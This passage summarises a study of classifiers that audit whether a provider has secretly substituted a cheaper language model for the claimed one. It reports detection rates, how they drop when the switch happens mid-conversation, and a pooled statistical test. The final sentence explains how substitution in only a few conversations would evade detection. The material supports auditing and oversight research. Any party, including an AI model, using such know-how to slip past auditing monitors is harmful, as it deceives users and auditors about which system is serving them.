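*Contagious Fingerprints*, from November 2026, shows how a classifier can lose sensitivity. Its classifiers score how much a reply resembles the claimed model's, and flag it if it scores lower than about 95% of the claimed model's own replies. They flagged 87% of replies when Anthropic's Haiku model secretly replaced its Sonnet model for a whole conversation. When Sonnet wrote the earlier replies and Haiku took over, the rate fell to 54%. For a MiniMax model that was not in the classifiers' training data, it fell from 97% to 55%. Training on conversations with such a switch raised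 the rate for Haiku only to 62% and didn't help with the MiniMax model.

These rates are for single replies, but a two-sample test can pool many. The classifiers wrongly flagged between 6% and 10% of genuine replies. If the auditor collects one reply from each of 20 separate conversations and raises an alarm when the classifier flags at least five, the false alarm rate is about 4% even at the 10% error rate. When the classifier flags 54% of the substitute's replies, the same rule detects the substitution more than 99% of the time. A provider could lower that detection rate by substituting the model in only a few conversations, and the auditor would then need many more replies.
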